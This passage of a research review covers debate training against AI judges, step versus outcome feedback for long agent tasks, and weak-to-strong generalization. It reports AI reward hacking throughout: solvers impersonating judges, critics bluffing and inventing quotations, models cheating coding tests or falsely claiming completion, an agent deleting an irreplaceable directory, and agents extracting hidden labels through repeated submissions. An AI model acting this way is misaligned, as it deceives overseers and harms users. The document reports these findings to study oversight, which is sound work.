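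Kenton's team tested this on problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The policy was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed frozen throughout. The judge could solve about 67% of the test problems itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon overtook it. Each round of training went as follows:

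1. The policy acts as the solver. It reasons in private, then writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. The same policy acts as the critic. It reads the problem and the visible solution, and writes a criticism of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
3. The judge reads both texts and decides whether the final answer is correct. It does this eight times.
4. If a share r of the eight votes goes to the solver, the solver's reward is r and the critic's is 1 − r.

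With six votes out of eight, for example, the solver earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The team compared this setup with a baseline that had no critic and with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checked the final answer. Only the RLVR run used the true answers for training, while the other runs used them just to measure what the policy had learned.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
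|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers (RLVR) | 77.3% |

The performance gap recovered is therefore

(74.7 − 72.6) ÷ (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 ÷ 4.7 ≈ 0.45

The baseline in this formula is a policy already trained on the judge's verdicts, so the 45% measures only what the critic added. The gap is also narrow, so if debate's peak had been one point lower or higher, the score would have been about 23% or 66%. The team pooled three runs of the baseline and four of debate, but had only one run of RLVR. It estimated a 99.9% probability that debate's peak was really higher than the baseline's, but acknowledged that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

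### Why holding the peak matters more

How accuracy changed during training matters more than the two extra points. Without a critic, accuracy peaked and then fell while the reward kept rising. With a critic, accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed there.

A developer who has the true answers can stop training when accuracy peaks, but would then not need a judge. A developer without them sees only the rising reward and has reason to keep training. In one of Wang's runs, which used the weakest judge in the table, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy was at its best after 40 steps, about 4 points above its starting accuracy. After 150 steps it was 18 points below where it started, and the judge accepted 99% of its answers. Likewise, only someone with the true answers could have picked out the 72.6% figure for DeepMind's baseline, so the comparison favors the baseline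 more than real use would.

The team tracked the judge itself with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which combines all four kinds of verdict:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP counts the correct answers the judge accepts, TN the wrong answers it rejects, FP the wrong answers it accepts, and FN the correct answers it rejects. A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth has an MCC of 0. In the earlier invented example, MCC falls from 0.62 to 0.14 when the judge comes to accept 80% of wrong answers instead of 30%. MCC fell steadily in the DeepMind baseline but stayed stable for much longer with a critic.

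In transcripts from the baseline, the solver won by using authoritative language, declaring problems flawed, and writing passages in the voice of the judge or a critic. This impersonation appeared in about 90% of its answers by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. Instructing the judge to ignore persuasive language evidently wasn't enough.

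In one problem, the solver had to count the orders in which a secretary might type the remaining letters after lunch, given that the eighth of the day's nine letters was already typed. It answered 128 because it assumed that the ninth letter would be the first one typed after lunch. The correct answer is 704, since the ninth letter might already be finished or might arrive after some of the others had been typed. The solver also wrote that "Bob can't find flaws". Bob is the critic's name, but this run had no critic. The judge repeated the faulty argument and accepted it.

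With a critic, the solver did not develop these habits, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. In one transcript, it derived a minimum value from a condition that was necessary but not sufficient. The critic explained in fewer than 100 words that the supposed minimum was unattainable, because the equation behind it had only one real root and the problem required three. The judge then ruled against the solver.

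*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* doesn't fully explain why debate kept the judge reliable, or why accuracy levelled off below RLVR. Two simpler changes failed. When the judge was asked to choose the better of two solutions, the solver learned to hack the reward faster than in the baseline. When the solver had to write short numbered steps, its accuracy peaked lower and then fell more steeply. The second failure is some evidence against the idea that smaller pieces are easier to judge, although the team suspects the format interfered with the solver's mathematics.

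### Weaker judges and an extra round

The team also weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. The baseline then failed much sooner. Adding a critic helped, and letting the solver reply to the critic helped more. With the solver's reply, training against the weakened judge produced a policy almost as accurate as the normal judge did with only a critic. The solver's reply did not help the normal judge.

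This fits the earlier finding that rebuttals rarely change a capable judge's verdict, and suggests that they become useful when the judge can't check the first criticism without help. But the arguments were worse. The critic invented quotations and bluffed about errors, and the solver replied in capital letters and made accusations. The judge's verdicts improved anyway, perhaps because the exchange drew its attention back to the mathematics.

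In another test, the team told the solver to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and the policy reached about the same peak accuracy as before, because solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer. The reward also discouraged honesty in the critic. One version of its prompt told it to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training, but the critic gets no reward for confirming a solution under the 1 − r rule, and by the end it rarely did.

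### What critics learn to do

Without a word limit, the critic's replies grew until it won on almost every problem. In a post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Kenton and their team report that accuracy then collapsed. The judge favoured length, a common bias in AI judges. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) padded answers with generic filler and measured how far this swayed judges. The score was 0.547 for a small Qwen model and still about 0.13 for much stronger models.

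Word limits stopped the critic from winning by length, but they also leave less room to explain a subtle error. A hundred words may be enough to explain a missing root, but not a doubtful assumption in a statistical analysis. The DeepMind team considers judge hacking the default outcome of debate training unless something restrains the players. It found a restraint that worked in a setting where it could measure accuracy against true answers. A developer without true answers could still see from the rewards that a critic was winning every debate, but could miss a subtler imbalance. For fuzzy tasks, the team suggests using a stronger model, kept out of training, in place of true answers.

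Brown-Cohen and Kenton's team is not too worried about a dishonest critic, because it keeps only the solver's first answer once training is over. The team compares the critic to a highly motivated lawyer who argues one side whatever the facts, and accepts that the critic may lie as long as its attacks push the solver towards correct solutions. The actual critics fell short of even that role, because they pointed out real mistakes but surrounded them with bold type, capital letters and demands that the judge rule against a catastrophic flaw.

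A further experiment suggests that the judge limited the critic's progress. The team froze the solver and trained only the critic, using true answers. When rewarded for classifying solutions as right or wrong, the critic learned to do so reasonably well. When rewarded for getting the judge to reach the right verdict, it improved only slowly. The critic could recognise many errors that it couldn't convince the judge of, possibly because the judge's verdicts were too inconsistent or too hard to change. A stronger critic may therefore add little unless the judge improves too.

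The choice of task limits these results in two ways. First, each problem had a single answer that a program could check. A research report has no such answer, and its judge may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from a plausible one. Second, the judge had to rule on the final answer, not the reasoning. The answer could still be right even if the critic exposed a bad step, so the judge might have to solve the problem, which is work that debate is supposed to spare the judge. Debate might do better on tasks where a faulty step is enough reason to reject the solution.

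### Whether the critic needs training

Another team ran a similar experiment in 2026 with an open model, Qwen3-30B, as both solver and critic and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. In the one set of runs the team reported, debate improved the solver's accuracy on competition mathematics more than the judge alone did, but less than true answers did. But the judge got worse, and in the version with a rebuttal it began rejecting many correct solutions after about 50 steps, because the critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, general terms. Sometimes the critic first agreed with a solution and then condemned it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

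The solver could still improve because the algorithm compares attempts at the same problem. Suppose a correct solution used to win seven of the judge's eight votes and a wrong one used to win five. If each loses four votes to harsh criticism, the correct one still leads by three votes to one, and the algorithm still favours it. The errors were also less harmful than the opposite kind because, as Elasky and colleagues note, rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward. Neither point helps the solver once the critic wins every vote, because all attempts then earn zero. That may be why accuracy collapsed in DeepMind's runs without word limits.

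Differences in design may explain why one judge got worse and the other didn't. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* notes that the Qwen model could already solve most of its problems, and that the other team had to limit the model's reasoning to 768 tokens to leave room for improvement. A critic that mostly sees correct solutions has few real errors to report, so inventing them may be its best way to win. DeepMind's problems were harder, its critic could reason privately at length, and its word limits left less space for rhetoric. Both critics replied to a finished solution, so that advantage alone can't explain the difference.

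Arcadia Alignment, a research group that works on debate, asked which part of the game does the work. It replaced training with best-of-n selection, in which a model makes n attempts and keeps the one the judge scores highest. For each of 28 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 criticisms of each solution and 20 replies to each criticism, at a cost of about $500 per question. With a pool of N solutions ranked from worst to best by the judge's score, the chance of selecting the one at rank i is

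(i ÷ N)ⁿ − ((i − 1) ÷ N)ⁿ

A random choice from 50 solutions picks the top one 2% of the time, while selection with n = 10 picks it about 18% of the time. The group could increase this selection pressure on the solver and the critic separately without training either.

On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone raised that score but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic reversed the fall, and adding a reply raised accuracy further. Replies also helped on grid puzzles but did harm on formal proofs. Giving the solver more tokens to think with didn't reproduce the gains on programming and puzzles, though it did better than debate on proofs. Selecting the most damaging criticisms made no clear difference on any of the three tasks, so a critic that followed its prompt was about as useful as an optimised one.

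The DeepMind team reached the opposite conclusion. In its preliminary runs, frozen critics did no better than no critic, so it called training the critic alongside the solver essential. The two results may be compatible, because best-of-n only selects among solutions the model already writes, while a solver in training has many steps in which to learn to write answers whose flaws a fixed critic misses. Arcadia Alignment also points out that its method can't reveal a trick that spreads from one question to another, as the impersonation of the judge did. It had too few questions to detect a small benefit from optimising the critic, and thinks doing so might help under stronger pressure. Developers can use best-of-n to reject a bad set of rules without spending compute on a training run, but rules that do well under best-of-n may still fail in training.

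### Replacing the judge with a jury

If a policy can learn one judge's weaknesses, several different judges might be harder to fool. Carro and colleagues summarise Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) as arguing that a judge's systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win, and that a diverse jury might reduce this risk. A jury wouldn't help if most of its members shared the same weakness.

DeepMind's eight votes came from one model, so they smoothed out its inconsistency without removing its biases. The correlation between judges' errors, ρ, indicates how much each extra vote adds. By a standard formula, n equally correlated votes reduce random error as much as

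n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. When *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* drew repeated votes from the same family of models, ρ was between 0.94 and 0.97 for Qwen3 and around 0.7 for the stronger MiniMax models. At 0.7, seven votes are worth about 1.3 independent ones. Mixing families helped less than one would expect from independent judges. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best jury of three was right 89.61% of the time, just 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge and at three times the cost, because the top judges made mostly the same mistakes.

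Carro and colleagues likewise saw no reliable benefit from enlarging panels of AI judges from three to seven. Their debaters argued for fixed statements, so the results concern ordinary cases. Voudouris and colleagues instead stress the worst claims a debater could find, which are the claims that training pushes a policy towards. A diverse jury might still help against such claims, even if it adds little accuracy on average, because a trick would have to fool most of the judges instead of just one. Testing this would mean training a policy against the jury, which none of these studies did.

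### What deployed models do

People's judgments can fail in the same way. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) showed that reinforcement learning from human feedback can teach a model to write answers that are convincing but factually flawed.

Similar behaviour has appeared in commercial models. Bowkis and colleagues cite two figures that developers published in the first half of 2026, both from impossible coding tasks, where a model could appear to succeed only by cheating or lying. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished in 29% of samples. The figures measure different behaviour, so they don't show which model was more honest. Both overstate how often a user would meet the problem, since most real tasks can be done. Both models now have successors, and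 METR caught OpenAI's newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, hiding exploits in its submissions.

Neither figure shows which rewards produced the behaviour. The DeepMind team worries that a coding agent rewarded for altering its tests may learn the general lesson that the end justifies the means, and apply it elsewhere. A critic that reported the alteration could remove the reward before the habit formed. But it would first have to find the alteration in a record that can run to millions of tokens, whereas DeepMind's critics only had to read one solution to a mathematics problem.

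## Whether long tasks should be judged by step or by result

A developer training an agent on a task of several hundred steps can reward the result or each step. Outcome feedback gives the whole trajectory one score, as DeepMind's judge did for each mathematics solution. Step feedback, which many papers call process supervision, scores every action separately, usually with a process reward model trained to predict whether a step is correct.

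### What one number leaves out

A trajectory's probability is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and taking the logarithm turns that product into a sum. For a trajectory of T steps, the simplest training rule therefore becomes

(R − b) × [∇ log π(a₁ | h₁) + … + ∇ log π(a_T | h_T)]

Here R is the reward for the result, b is the average reward across attempts, aₜ is the agent's action at step t, and hₜ is everything that came before it. The same factor, R − b, multiplies every step. If an agent takes 499 good steps and one that makes the task fail, training makes all 500 less likely. Working out which steps caused the failure is the problem of credit assignment. More attempts help, because good steps also occur in attempts that succeed. Step feedback instead gives each step its own factor.

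Length makes the problem worse. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, its errors are independent, and any uncorrected error ruins the task.

| Share of errors repaired | Success on 100 steps | Success on 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.7% |
| 30% | 50% | 3% |
| 90% | 90% | 61% |

If mistakes are never repaired, there is about a 95% chance that all eight attempts at a 500-step task fail, in which case feedback on results alone gives the policy nothing to learn from. Step feedback would still distinguish an attempt that went wrong at step 400 from one that went wrong at step 4.

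Checking every step also takes a lot of time. At two minutes a step, a person needs about 17 hours to check 500 steps, and about 133 hours to check eight attempts at one task. Developers therefore need models to do most of the checking, and the policy is rewarded for steps that those models rate as correct, even if they are wrong.

In theory, outcome feedback may need less help than this suggests. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that learning from outcomes takes more data than learning from steps by at most a factor polynomial in the number of steps, provided that the data cover enough of the relevant situations. But that factor could be large. If it were the square of the number of steps, a 500-step task would need 250,000 times as much data. The theorem also covers only the amount of data needed, so it wouldn't help if the judge scored the results wrongly.

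### How one error leads to the next

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that agents were more likely to make an error right after another one, whereas the table assumes that an error at one step doesn't affect the next. The paper covered 2,518 agent runs from software engineering, computer use and biological data analysis. In software engineering, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. After a first mistake, agents completed the task in only 30.5% of runs, so the middle row of the table is more realistic than the last one for agents working alone.

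Clustering also means that more runs contain no errors. If each step depends only on the one before it, the software figures imply that about 4.8% of steps are wrong. Independent errors at that rate would leave 25% of 28-step runs free of mistakes, whereas clustered errors leave about 43%. The remaining runs contain more errors each, many of them consequences of an earlier one. A developer who penalises every wrong step equally may therefore punish one bad decision repeatedly.

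In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (November 2026), Wang, Wen and colleagues traced such errors through 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The original error typically occurred 18% of the way through a run. In 74 runs the agents kept the wrong information and reused it, and in 23 the error cascaded. Evidence against the error appeared before the failure in 68 runs, but agents acted on it in only 7. Even when something flagged a problem, no response fully removed the wrong information. Agents typically changed their next action but kept the belief that had misled them.

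Claude did the annotation in this study, and nobody measured its agreement with human annotators on the same questions. Where people had already marked a decisive mistake, the starting point Claude marked was within one step of it 59% of the time. The sample also contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents correct their errors.

Wang and colleagues also describe an agent whose task was to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. A judge who read only one of those turns would see an agent sensibly waiting for an answer. Outcome feedback would correctly give the run no reward, but it would penalize the waiting as much as the misdirected message.

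An overseer can have little time to intervene in a failing run. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) had people check and finalise the labels on 1,184 failed runs by coding agents. Half of the runs had gone decisively wrong by step 7. By about step 12, half had reached a point from which the agent never recovered, but it took until about step 16 for half to show any outward sign of failure. An overseer who waits for an error message will often be too late to save the run, though the record can still be useful for training.

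### What the mathematics experiments showed

The early evidence comes from mathematics, where people can check both the answer and the reasoning. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) compared a model trained on whether its final answers were right with one trained to imitate people's worked solutions. They got similar shares of school arithmetic problems wrong, 23.5% and 22.3%. But when the answer was right, the first model's reasoning contained a mistake 19.8% of the time, compared with 11.4% for the second. One solution stated that "there are 2 days in a day" but still correctly concluded that someone uses 12 face masks in two days.

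A reward model can learn to check steps without any step labels. Uesato and colleagues trained one only to predict whether the final answer would be right. Its scores matched human judgments of the steps 85% of the time but matched the labels it was trained on only 77% of the time, probably because following the reasoning was easier than solving the problem. Training with this reward model instead of checking answers directly cut reasoning errors from 12.4% to 5.5%.

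Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) use the same effect deliberately in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*. Their model labels each step and then predicts whether the answer is right, but it is rewarded only for the prediction. This avoids the cost of having people label steps. It also avoids a common substitute for human labels, which is to continue from a step many times and count how often the answer is right. That count can be misleading, because a capable model may recover from a bad step.

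Judging a long task by its result relies on bad steps leading to bad results. Uesato and colleagues expect this link to be stronger in mathematics than in other areas, where an agent might, for example, get better ratings from its users by manipulating them.

OpenAI collected step labels on a much larger scale. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) used about 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions to train a process reward model. The model then chose the best of many solutions to each problem. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, its choice was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers. Lightman and colleagues attribute the advantage to credit assignment, since step labels show where a solution goes wrong. Most solutions to hard problems contain an error somewhere, so marking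 a whole solution wrong adds little information.

Those two models had different training sets, but step feedback also did better in a smaller comparison that used the same solutions for both. But Lightman and colleagues never used either judge to train the model that wrote the solutions. Their result shows that step labels produce a better judge, but not that this judge would stay accurate while a model was trained against it.

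### Whether models can read a long trajectory

An agent's record is harder to judge than an algebra solution. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to find the first mistake in each failed run. The highest accuracy was 26.8% on software runs and 32.3% on computer-use runs, and accuracy fell as runs got longer. The models were better at telling whether a run had failed, though some raised too many false alarms and others missed too many failures.

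When errors are rare, even a fairly accurate judge can flag more correct steps than wrong ones. Suppose 5 of 500 steps are wrong and a judge is right about each step 95% of the time. It will flag about 5 wrong steps and 25 correct ones, so five in six flags will be mistaken. A consistent bias against some kind of good step would do more harm in training than these scattered mistakes.

*Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) found such consistent errors when judges compared pairs of trajectories. The judges often preferred agents that made unnecessary tool calls to agents that answered directly, and gave credit for retrying a failed action even when the retry could not work. A policy trained on these judgments could learn to add useless calls and retries. The judges' accuracy also dropped sharply beyond 32,000 tokens, where several did worse than chance.

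Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a small model with 4 billion parameters, on 1,904 trajectories with a label for every step. They rewarded it by multiplying two rates, the share of correct steps it approved and the share of wrong steps it caught. Most steps are correct, and a verifier that approved all of them would score 0.5 if the two rates were averaged, but it scores zero when they are multiplied. Scout was better than the leading models at finding the first mistake in a trajectory, including in scientific work that it had not trained on.

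When Scout chose among several attempts by an agent, success rose from 81.8% to 90.2% on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, but only from 75.6% to 78.0% on SWE-bench, which uses real software bugs. As in Lightman and colleagues' experiment, nobody trained an agent on Scout's verdicts. There is some evidence that a judge's accuracy matters in training. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) ranked judges by how accurately they assessed agents operating phones, then used them to train agents, and found that more accurate judges produced better agents.

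A judge also needs the material a claim is based on. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) gave three judges claims to check, with and without the source documents. The judges scored 57% to 59% without the documents and 78% to 80% with them. These scores average accuracy on good claims and accuracy on bad claims, so guessing would score 50%. Using a more expensive judge did not make up for a missing source.

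Bad feedback also made work worse. In a test of instruction following, a model's first answers met 84% of the requirements, but only 70% after it revised them on the advice of a judge who hadn't seen the instructions. Simply telling the model to revise raised the figure from 84% to 87%.

In the survey analysis, a judge who sees the code that deletes blank rows but not the survey's documentation will probably approve the code as routine. The judge need not reread everything. Kumar and colleagues found that the most relevant 11% of a source preserved 98% of a judge's ability to find errors, but on a long task someone has to identify that 11%.

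### Training on verdicts about steps

Step rewards give a policy new ways to cheat, such as changing how it divides a solution into steps. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes models that split simple operations into many tiny steps to raise the proportion of correct ones. For example, a solution with eight correct steps and two wrong ones scores 80%. If the policy splits each correct step into five, 40 of 42 steps are correct and the score rises to 95%, with both mistakes still there. When a different rule diluted the reward across steps, models put the entire solution into one step.

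Adding up step scores creates another loophole. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the reward for a step as the logarithm of the probability that it is correct. This logarithm is never above zero, so if a developer sums these rewards, an answer with no steps gets the highest possible total. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports a similar problem in practice, in which a policy learned to earn high rewards with empty or nonsensical answers.

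These failures are avoidable, at least in mathematics. *ScalePRM* trained a policy on a model's judgments, with penalties and format rules, and got better results on competition problems than training on the true answers did. Unlike an answer key, a judge that examines the reasoning can refuse to reward a lucky answer.

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained a model to write proofs, which often have no final answer to check. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, they first trained a verifier on experts' scores of 0, 0.5 or 1 for whole proofs. The verifier could earn full reward by guessing the score and inventing flaws to justify it, so they added a second check on whether the flaws were real. The quality of the verifier's analyses, as measured by that same check, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores were no less accurate.

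The policy then wrote proofs and assessed them itself. Its reward, for answers in the required format, was

0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score

The self-assessment scores well only if it matches the verifier's verdict and describes real flaws. If the verifier gives a proof zero, a self-assessment that accurately admits the failure still earns the policy a reward of 0.24, while one that calls the proof perfect earns nothing. This directly rewards honesty about bad work, but only about flaws the verifier can find.

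The final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition in which the best human score was 90. Experts graded these proofs, so the results are strong evidence that training a policy on a model's verdicts can make it better at long reasoning, not just more persuasive. The model also used a lot of compute at test time, starting with 64 proofs per problem and 64 assessments of each proof.

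In the last two rounds of training, models replaced all the human labellers. The system labelled a proof correct if repeated checks found no confirmed flaw. In spot checks, these labels agreed well with experts' judgments. But if every check misses a flaw, the system labels the flawed proof correct, and the next verifier learns from that label to miss the flaw too. Mathematicians can catch this by reading a sample of proofs, but experts wouldn't catch it on tasks where they miss the same flaws as the verifier.

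Other methods score only the result and try to divide the credit among the steps more accurately. *AttnSR* (2026) estimates which steps contributed to the final response by using the policy's attention, the internal weights that determine how much each earlier part of the text affects the next. It then rewards or penalises those steps according to the result. In ScienceWorld, a simulated environment for simple science tasks, this improved performance and cut the number of interactions by 29.9%. The method has no step judge for the policy to fool, but if the result gets the wrong score, training reinforces the wrong steps more precisely.

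### Code that passes its tests

Outcome feedback is only as good as the check on the result, and even programming tests miss much of what people want. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Its code passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time. METR reviewed 15 of the submissions by hand, including four that had passed, and found none ready to merge.

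All four passing submissions lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each one, about a third of the time the original developers took to do such a task from scratch. METR had not asked the projects' maintainers to review the submissions, and four is a very small sample.

In a larger follow-up by METR (2026), four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes to three projects without being told who wrote them. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for how strict and inconsistent reviewers are. Some of the rejected changes had poor style, but others broke unrelated code or didn't fix the original problem. METR's rough estimates of Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon on these tasks were 50 minutes when judged by tests and 8 minutes when judged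 by whether maintainers would accept the changes.

METR doesn't treat the gap as a fixed limit on what models can do, because newer models have since been released and the agents couldn't respond to comments as a human developer would. The gap still matters for training, whatever its cause, because a reward based on these tests gives full marks to code that maintainers would reject.

Replacing the tests with maintainers would introduce other errors, since maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that their own projects had already merged. OpenAI points out in a review of coding benchmarks that tests can also be too strict, because developers often write them for one particular change. METR looked for valid solutions that the tests had rejected and found one among 27 issues.

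Judging each step would only partly close the gap. A step judge might notice a line that breaks other code, but missing documentation is not an error in any step the agent took, so somebody has to compare the finished work with everything it should contain.

### Which tasks suit which feedback

Uesato and colleagues recommend outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and step feedback elsewhere. Laying out a computer chip suits outcome feedback, because software can measure the chip's area and power use. A person judging each placement would need deep expertise and might still reject a good move because it was unfamiliar. Step feedback tends to limit a policy to methods its overseer understands, which makes the policy easier to supervise but may make it less capable.

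Step feedback is more useful when an agent can do harm on the way to a good result. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in their runs, three-quarters of them irreversible. One agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long experiment. It then finished its task, and the benchmark counted the run as a success. A search for suspicious commands missed 77% of the unsafe actions, so finding them required reading the full record.

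Another argument for judging by step concerns incentives. If an assistant can get better ratings later by making its users easier to please, outcome feedback over the whole period rewards it for doing so. If an overseer instead scores each action by whether it seems right, without waiting for the later ratings, the assistant gains nothing from influencing its users this way. Uesato and colleagues note that the behaviour could still arise for other reasons. The incentive returns if the overseer judges a step by how well things turned out.

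Most long agent tasks fall between these cases. Software has tests, but they are incomplete, so a developer could require the tests to pass and also have a judge check the record for damage, cheating and missing work. The judge would have less to decide, although the policy could still learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

Some failures would escape both kinds of feedback. Rahman and colleagues found no single decisive mistake in about 43% of failed runs, because problems built up gradually. In those runs, a step judge has no obvious step to blame, and a result check can't show what went wrong. Neither would catch a poor choice of research question in time if the agent ran every experiment competently and reported it accurately.

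## Whether skill learned on checkable tasks carries over

Researchers cannot directly confirm that skill has carried over to a task that no one can check. Most experiments therefore use a substitute task whose answers the researchers know but withhold from training.

### Weak teachers and strong students

In their 2023 weak-to-strong experiments, Burns and colleagues trained a small teacher model on correct answers, then trained a larger student model on the teacher's labels for new questions, including the wrong ones. All the models were related to GPT-4, and the largest used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest.

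The student almost always did better than its teacher. How much of the performance gap it recovered depended on the task.

| Task | Gap recovered by simple training | Effect of the best remedy |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions | Over 20% with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students | From about 25% to nearly 80% with the weakest teacher and largest student |
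| Finding the best move in chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest teachers, over 40% for some small gaps in size | A clear improvement, mostly for large students |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answer people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% | About 10 to 20 points more |

On the language questions, the remedy was to reinforce the student's confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the teacher's labels. On chess, the remedy was to use a series of models of intermediate size, each of which labelled puzzles for the next. This is a small version of Leike's plan to have each generation of models judge its successor. Using intermediate models helped only slightly on the language questions and not at all on predicting preferences.

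The preference result matters most here because it concerns reward models. Burns and colleagues didn't train a policy against any of these models, so they couldn't tell whether the gains would have lasted through such training.

The students also copied some of their teachers' mistakes. In many cases, they agreed with the teacher noticeably more often than it was right, which is possible only if they repeated some of its wrong answers. When a student was much larger than its teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen all the labels once. Stopping at the peak would have recovered another 15 points of the performance gap on the language questions and 5 on preferences, but finding the peak requires correct answers. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives theoretical support for stopping early and identifies the teacher's quality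 as one of the main limits on the student.

Larger student models copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller ones did, which is encouraging. Burns and colleagues warn that this may not hold when the teachers are people. Pretraining gives a model much more practice at imitating humans than at imitating smaller models, so it may find human errors much easier to learn. The pretraining text probably also contained questions like those in the tests, with answers written by people, whereas a model with superhuman skills may never have seen examples of those skills.

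### Agents that search for better methods

In 2026, Wen and colleagues at Anthropic gave the same problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods on a set of chat preferences, and recovered at most 23% of the gap. The nine copies recovered 97% within five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000.

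Several of their methods relied on what the student already knew. One recovered 93% of the gap by adjusting the student to give confident answers that didn't depend on the order of the options. For example, a model that prefers answer A to answer B should still prefer A when B comes first. Checking this doesn't require correct labels, but a consistent model can still be wrong.

The researchers then tried two of the methods on tasks they had set aside. According to Anthropic, the best method recovered 94% of the gap on checking mathematics and 47% on checking code, where the human-tuned methods recovered about half as much. The other recovered 75% on mathematics but made the student worse at code, because it relied on the untrained student's guesses, which were poor for code.

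A trial on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, produced a half-point improvement, which could have been chance. The method estimated how reliable each of the teacher's labels was and weighed that against the student's own preference, but Sonnet's preferences were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect they elicited those preferences poorly. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the technical account identifies it as one that had recovered 78% of the gap on the small models.

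The search also depended on correct answers, because the agents saw their score after each attempt. They could submit as often as they liked, so the 97% may partly reflect trial and error against the test.

Some agents cheated by changing a single answer, resubmitting and working out the correct label from the change in score. They also found that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, so they could ignore the teacher. On coding tasks, they ran the programs. Nobody on the team had predicted these tricks. The tricks that exploited patterns in the data also worked on the harder test problems, so testing on unfamiliar questions wouldn't have exposed them. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught.

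### Short problems chained into long ones

Weak-to-strong experiments mostly use short questions. In *H1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) tested whether practice on short problems can prepare a model for longer ones. They joined school arithmetic problems so that each answer became a number in the next. In one chain, Weng earns $10 babysitting, and Betty wants a wallet that costs ten times that amount. The $5 Betty still needs becomes the number of pages in a letter that James writes to two friends twice a week, and the final answer is the 1,040 pages he writes in a year. The model had to solve the whole chain, and its reward depended only on the final number.

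They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on single problems, then on chains of two, three, four and finally five. The table compares it with a model trained with the same amount of computing power on single problems only.

| Problems in the chain | Before training | Single problems only | Chains of up to five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.8% | 86.8% | 86.0% |
| 2 | 35.1% | 37.1% | 58.5% |
| 3 | 20.1% | 21.4% | 36.4% |
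| 5 | 3.6% | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| 8 | 0% | 0% | 2.2% |

Getting better at single problems barely helped with chains. If errors were independent, a model that solves 82.8% of single problems should solve 68.5% of pairs, yet it solved 35.1%. Motwani and colleagues therefore model the chance of solving a chain of h problems as

s_h = s_{h−1} × p × σ_h

where p is the chance of solving a single problem and σ_h is the chance of carrying the earlier results forward correctly. By this formula, σ₂ was about 0.51 before training and 0.79 afterwards, so most of the improvement on pairs came from carrying results forward.

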